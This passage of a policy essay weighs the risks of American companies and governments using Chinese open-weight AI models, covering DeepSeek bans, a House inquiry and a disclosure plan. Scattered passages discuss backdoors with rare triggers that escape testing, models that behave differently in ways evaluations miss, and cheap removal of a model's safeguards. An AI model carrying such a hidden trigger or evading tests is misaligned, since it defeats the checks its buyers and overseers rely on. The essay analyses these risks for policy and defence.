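| 99% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

However good the tests are, the Chinese model remains about ten times as risky in this buyer's estimate. But if the tests are excellent, both risks are so small that the buyer would probably choose on price and quality. The buyer's initial opinion of the developer still matters a lot when the tests are poor.

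Lambert's companies and their critics can therefore both be right about different faults. The letter-sorting company can test fairly reliably whether a model obeys instructions hidden in sample letters, or praises a government when a customer asks about it. Knowing the developer's country adds little to those results. A backdoor with a rare trigger could escape almost any test, so testing can't easily reassure a company that distrusts the developer.

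### Companies that use Chinese models

Chinese models have spread despite these worries. In *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Reuters reported that the three most used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese in October 2026. But OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of large companies, and usage figures don't show how many companies refused to use Chinese models. Lambert's account could still hold for banks or government contractors, for example.

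Airbnb and DoorDash described their use of Chinese models to two committees of the US House of Representatives. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls each day.

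Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones, through approved American service providers that keep its data and operations separate. This arrangement addresses concerns about who can see customers' data, but Airbnb presumably still has no way to find out what Alibaba trained its model on.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, according to IANS. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so the developers' sales would be a poor measure of how widely American companies use their models.

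The committ chairmen fairly summarise why companies choose Chinese models in their letter to DoorDash, part of which the House Homeland Security Committee published in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They acknowledge that Chinese open-weight models can be capable and cheap, are easy to customise, and offer an alternative to "a small number of proprietary model providers". A company may therefore choose a Chinese model partly to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

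### Open data as a selling point

Lambert saw companies' distrust of Chinese models as an opportunity for Western developers that release models under permissive licences. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo and the OLMoTrace search tool, has gone furthest in presenting openness as a reason to trust its models.

Apertus, a Swiss project run by two universities and the national supercomputing centre, relies more on a legal argument. According to its technical report, the developers used publicly available text and removed material that website owners had asked crawlers not to take, even if the owners asked after it was collected. This would reassure a newspaper, but a company worried about backdoors would still need to search the corpus and test the model.

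NVIDIA publishes many of the datasets it uses to train its Nemotron models. This is a weaker reason to trust the models that began as Qwen weights, because Alibaba kept Qwen's training data secret.

### Bans on government use

American states began to restrict DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia. Virginia's order covers state employees and contractors using state equipment, and anyone using the state's wireless networks. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the reasons, including possible access to user data by the Chinese government and studies that found unencrypted data transmission. Most of these reasons apply to DeepSeek's app and online service, and would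 not apply to a copy of the weights on a disconnected server. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed broader bills that would also keep other Chinese models off state devices.

The US House Select Committee on China concluded in its report on DeepSeek, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, that the company sends Americans' data to China and manipulates answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee also judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models, and believed that the company used restricted American chips. Only the finding about manipulation concerns the content of the model's answers.

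The House Select Committee on China's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. MeriTalk reported that the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries, unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. Congress had not passed it when Moolenaar welcomed a narrower ban in October 2026, in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

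The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued that ban under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems, for which Congress had passed a separate law in December 2025.

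DHS mainly argues that prompts from government staff could reveal useful intelligence, because DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. DHS also cites security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app and warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Only this last warning would justify removing a model that an agency runs on its own isolated servers.

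Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would harm critical work. They have 60 days from when the order was issued. The order is dated 24 July 2026. Counted from that date, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also dates the order to July.

An agency may struggle to find everything the order covers. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that products other companies have built on DeepSeek are hard to track. A supplier might not know that a component it bought began as a DeepSeek model, so agencies would need lineage records, which few developers publish.

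The order also names only one developer and its affiliates. Reuters had reported in September that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, and an order against DeepSeek would not affect that use.

### European and Australian practice

Several other governments have restricted DeepSeek's service without judging how its models behave. Australia banned it from federal government devices in February 2025. A few days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because DeepSeek had not shown that users' data would be protected to European standards in China. The Czech government banned the company's products from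 public administration in July 2025.

The Italian and German decisions depend on where personal data goes and which law protects it. Either authority could have taken the same action against an American company that sent data somewhere without adequate protection. A German business that runs R1's weights on its own machines sends DeepSeek no customer data, although it must still comply with data protection law.

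The European Union's AI Act requires a training data summary regardless of the developer's country. A government can therefore act on some of the concerns behind American origin rules without naming China.

### The House inquiry

The two House committees began their joint inquiry in April 2026. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as examples of the developers concerned. The committees first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor and its Kimi-based Composer 2 model, and added DoorDash in July.

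*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes an inquiry into where the models came from, their training data and methods, and whether their developers had distilled other models without permission. The committees also asked how companies obtain the models and whether the United States offers a good enough alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee published the joint report on 20 November, with a classified annex.

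The report has five findings. The first is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, in ways that are hard to track. The second is that they do so because American developers offer nothing comparable at the price. The third is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. The report adds that American firms help supply Chinese developers' training data. IANS explains that some sell labelled data to Chinese laboratories, so a Chinese model's training data may be partly American for ordinary commercial reasons.

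The fourth finding is that China distributes open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology. The fifth is that the models are becoming more capable, and that their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

CrowdStrike's results support this fifth finding, because a standard coding test would not have included the political trigger words. But ordinary evaluations may miss faults in American models too, as the side effects of Claude Opus 4.7's business training suggest, so the finding is a good reason to test all models more carefully. The committees' case for singling out Chinese models depends on their further argument that the developers of those models increasingly "answer to Beijing".

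### The comparison with Huawei

In the foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese models to telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner see the same pattern in AI. They think finding every copy of a model could be much harder than finding a radio on a tower, because anyone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product.

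The comparison works well for tracking a model's origin. A buyer can easily miss a Chinese parent model, as Composer 2 shows, and the DHS order has created this problem for federal agencies.

It works less well for how hard a model is to remove. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one that is part of a larger system would take six months. IANS notes that a company can also keep using downloaded weights without the developer's support. But the company may come to depend on better future versions, and the developer can change the terms for those. The committees say some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

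The foreword also describes a danger that has little to do with which models American companies buy. The committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. They also warn that someone could remove the safeguards from the latest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars of computing. Attackers can download such models regardless of what American law requires of companies such as Airbnb. Buyers could protect themselves better by strengthening their defences than by avoiding Chinese models, and one group of the committees' recommendations concerns defence.

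### "Know What Is Running"

The committees make 12 recommendations in five groups, the first two titled "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the proposals, including a standard for where companies get their models, an AI bill of materials, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

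A bill of materials can also apply to models that aren't Chinese. In June 2026, Representative Bynum of Oregon offered an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that would add an AI "functional bill of materials" to the Defense Department's contract rules.

Systematic evaluation would be most informative if it included American open-weight models, the comparison that CAISI's security tests of GLM-5.2 lacked.

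The proposed bar on federal contract work could affect far more than government work. If the letter-sorting company also handled mail for a federal agency, it might have to replace its Chinese model for that contract, however well the model had done in tests. It might then replace the model for its other customers too, to avoid the trouble of running two.

### The disclosure plan

Two days before the joint report, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a different approach, which would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but Reuters could not establish whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing.

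A label of this kind would show customers a model's publisher or perhaps its lineage. It would give no information about the training data, and would not necessarily show whether the company had tested the model or could prevent data from leaving its servers. California's and the European Union's disclosure rules do cover training data.

The administration would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. A rule based on the publisher would cover the Qwen models Airbnb uses but leave out Composer 2 and the Nemotron models that began as Qwen. A rule based on inherited weights would cover all of these, but a company could comply only if its suppliers told it which models they had built on. If the rule also covered models trained on text generated by Qwen, few companies could be confident that they knew whether their models counted as Chinese.

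Moolenaar supported disclosure and told Reuters that risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own infrastructure. The risks of hidden behaviour and political slant do remain, but the risk of data access, which most existing bans cite, is much lower. The committees themselves accept that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

### China's objections and its own restrictions

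China has consistently objected that the United States treats commercial questions as security threats. After the DHS order became public, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would only hold back AI worldwide. Both promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies. Neither statement addresses the complaint that Chinese law could give the authorities access to DeepSeek's servers.

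China also restricts foreign models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators block services from abroad that don't comply with Chinese law. Under the security standard of February 2024, a company that bases a public service on someone else's model must use one that the authorities have registered, so a Chinese company can't simply download Llama and offer it to the public as a chatbot. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their models in China.

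The Chinese registration requirement doesn't formally name any country, but an American developer could hardly meet it without accepting Chinese rules on political content. Chinese regulators can exclude a model simply because it is unregistered, without showing that it is unreliable. In this respect China's practice resembles the American procurement bans that China objects to.

China's military also prefers domestic models. IANS reports that a tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The House committees are concerned about these tenders because major American companies use some of the same model families. But a military can download a public model without its developer's help, so a tender alone doesn't establish that DeepSeek works with the army.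 Any cautious buyer might also use an isolated network.

Chinese policy on open weights may be changing. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with products that are hard to give up. More recently, the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

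The committees interpret this as the next step in a plan to create dependence and then profit from it. Chinese officials may instead disagree about whether influence abroad is worth giving away their best technology, an argument also familiar in Washington. Either way, a buyer's current copy would keep working, but the buyer might not get the next model.

### Which evidence bears on which concern

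Officials and companies often run several concerns together when they call a Chinese model unsafe. Each concern needs different evidence.

| Concern | Training data | Lineage records | Behavioural tests | Hosting and company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | No help | Show which products contain the model | Show whether an agent gives data away | Show where data goes and who can see it |
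| Legal compulsion | No help | Identify the developer behind a product | No help | Show which law applies and who controls updates |
| Hidden behaviour | May reveal planted text, but cannot prove a model clean | Show which products may share a fault | May find it, but can miss rare triggers | Show how much damage it could do |
| Political slant | May help to explain it | Show whether it could be inherited | Measure it directly | Show whether the host adds filters |
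| Dependence | Helps others to build a substitute | Show how many products rely on one developer | Show whether a substitute does the job | Show licence terms and the cost of switching |
| Copying of American models | Strong evidence if it contains logged answers | Should list the teacher models | Suggestive at most | Link accounts and payments to a company |

Government access to users' data and government-ordered changes to a model are separate risks that are easy to confuse. If the letter-sorting company used DeepSeek's online service, Chinese authorities could demand its customers' letters from DeepSeek. If it ran the weights itself, DeepSeek would have no letters to hand over. The authorities could still have told DeepSeek to alter the model before releasing it, and no hosting arrangement can rule out hidden behaviour. Running the model on a server with no outside connection would stop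 a backdoor from sending letters abroad, but would do little to stop one that secretly puts certain letters in the wrong pile.

Political slant matters only if it affects the buyer's work. Lambert asked how many companies that adopt Chinese models will care how those models answer questions about China. A model that sorts complaints about late deliveries may never be asked about Taiwan. A school or a newspaper has much more reason to care. It should test American models for slant too, since some of them give answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

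Copying differs from the other concerns because the alleged victim is the American developer. A model trained on Claude's answers without permission might still serve the letter-sorting company well. The company may object on principle, or fear that sanctions will block its access to later versions, but it could not determine from its own tests whether the accusation is true.

Training data directly helps with only three of the six concerns: hidden behaviour, political slant and copying. It can't fully rule out hidden behaviour, and it helps more with finding the cause of slant than with measuring it. Willison's description of closed data as the root problem fits these three concerns fairly well, but not the concern about data access raised by Virginia, DHS and the European authorities. That concern would remain even if DeepSeek published its entire corpus.

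### Origin rules that need no technical proof

A government can have good reasons, such as jurisdiction, to restrict foreign models without showing that any of them is faulty. If an American developer conceals a serious flaw, American courts can order it to produce documents and pay damages, which would be much harder with a company in Hangzhou. A government may reasonably prefer suppliers it can investigate, especially for critical systems, even if every test so far has gone well. This reasoning applies in every country, so a European government could use it to restrict American models.

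Origin rules are also easy to apply. A procurement officer can look up a publisher's address in a minute, whereas testing a model properly takes specialists and must be repeated for each release. If the tests for the worst faults are weak, a simple origin rule may prevent more harm than a test that produces false confidence. The rule will also exclude models that would have caused no trouble. Whether excluding them is worthwhile depends on the use, which is why the chairmen's letter to DoorDash called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive and high-risk applications.

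Sanctions pressure or punish a company or a state. They can depend on facts about a company, such as ties to an army, that are unrelated to how its models behave. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies but does not stop anyone from downloading their models' weights.

Proposed sanctions for copying depend on evidence of what a company did, as well as on its country. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Bill Huizenga under which the government would first identify entities in China and Russia that had improperly extracted answers from American models, and then consider sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threat of sanctions in July was likewise conditional on a finding that Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property.

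The last reason is industrial policy. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The joint report's first group of recommendations has a similar aim. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that the report matters because it explains the risks of not competing seriously in cheap open models. A government can defend such a policy by citing jobs, future bargaining power or the danger of relying on a rival, without evidence of a backdoor.

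A government should judge its policy on foreign models by the policy's aims. If a subsidy produces a good American model at a competitive price, companies like DoorDash may switch to it without a ban. If a ban comes first, they may have to pay more or return to the few proprietary providers they wanted to avoid. In either case, it would be no easier to tell whether the model they use is safe.

A rule based on a model's origin requires evidence of that origin, even if it requires none about the model's behaviour. A ban on Chinese publishers lets through an American product built on Chinese weights, such as Composer 2, and a ban on Chinese weights could still let through a model trained on a Chinese model's outputs. A government worried about jurisdiction might accept both because it can sue the American seller, but one worried about inherited backdoors should accept neither without further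 tests.
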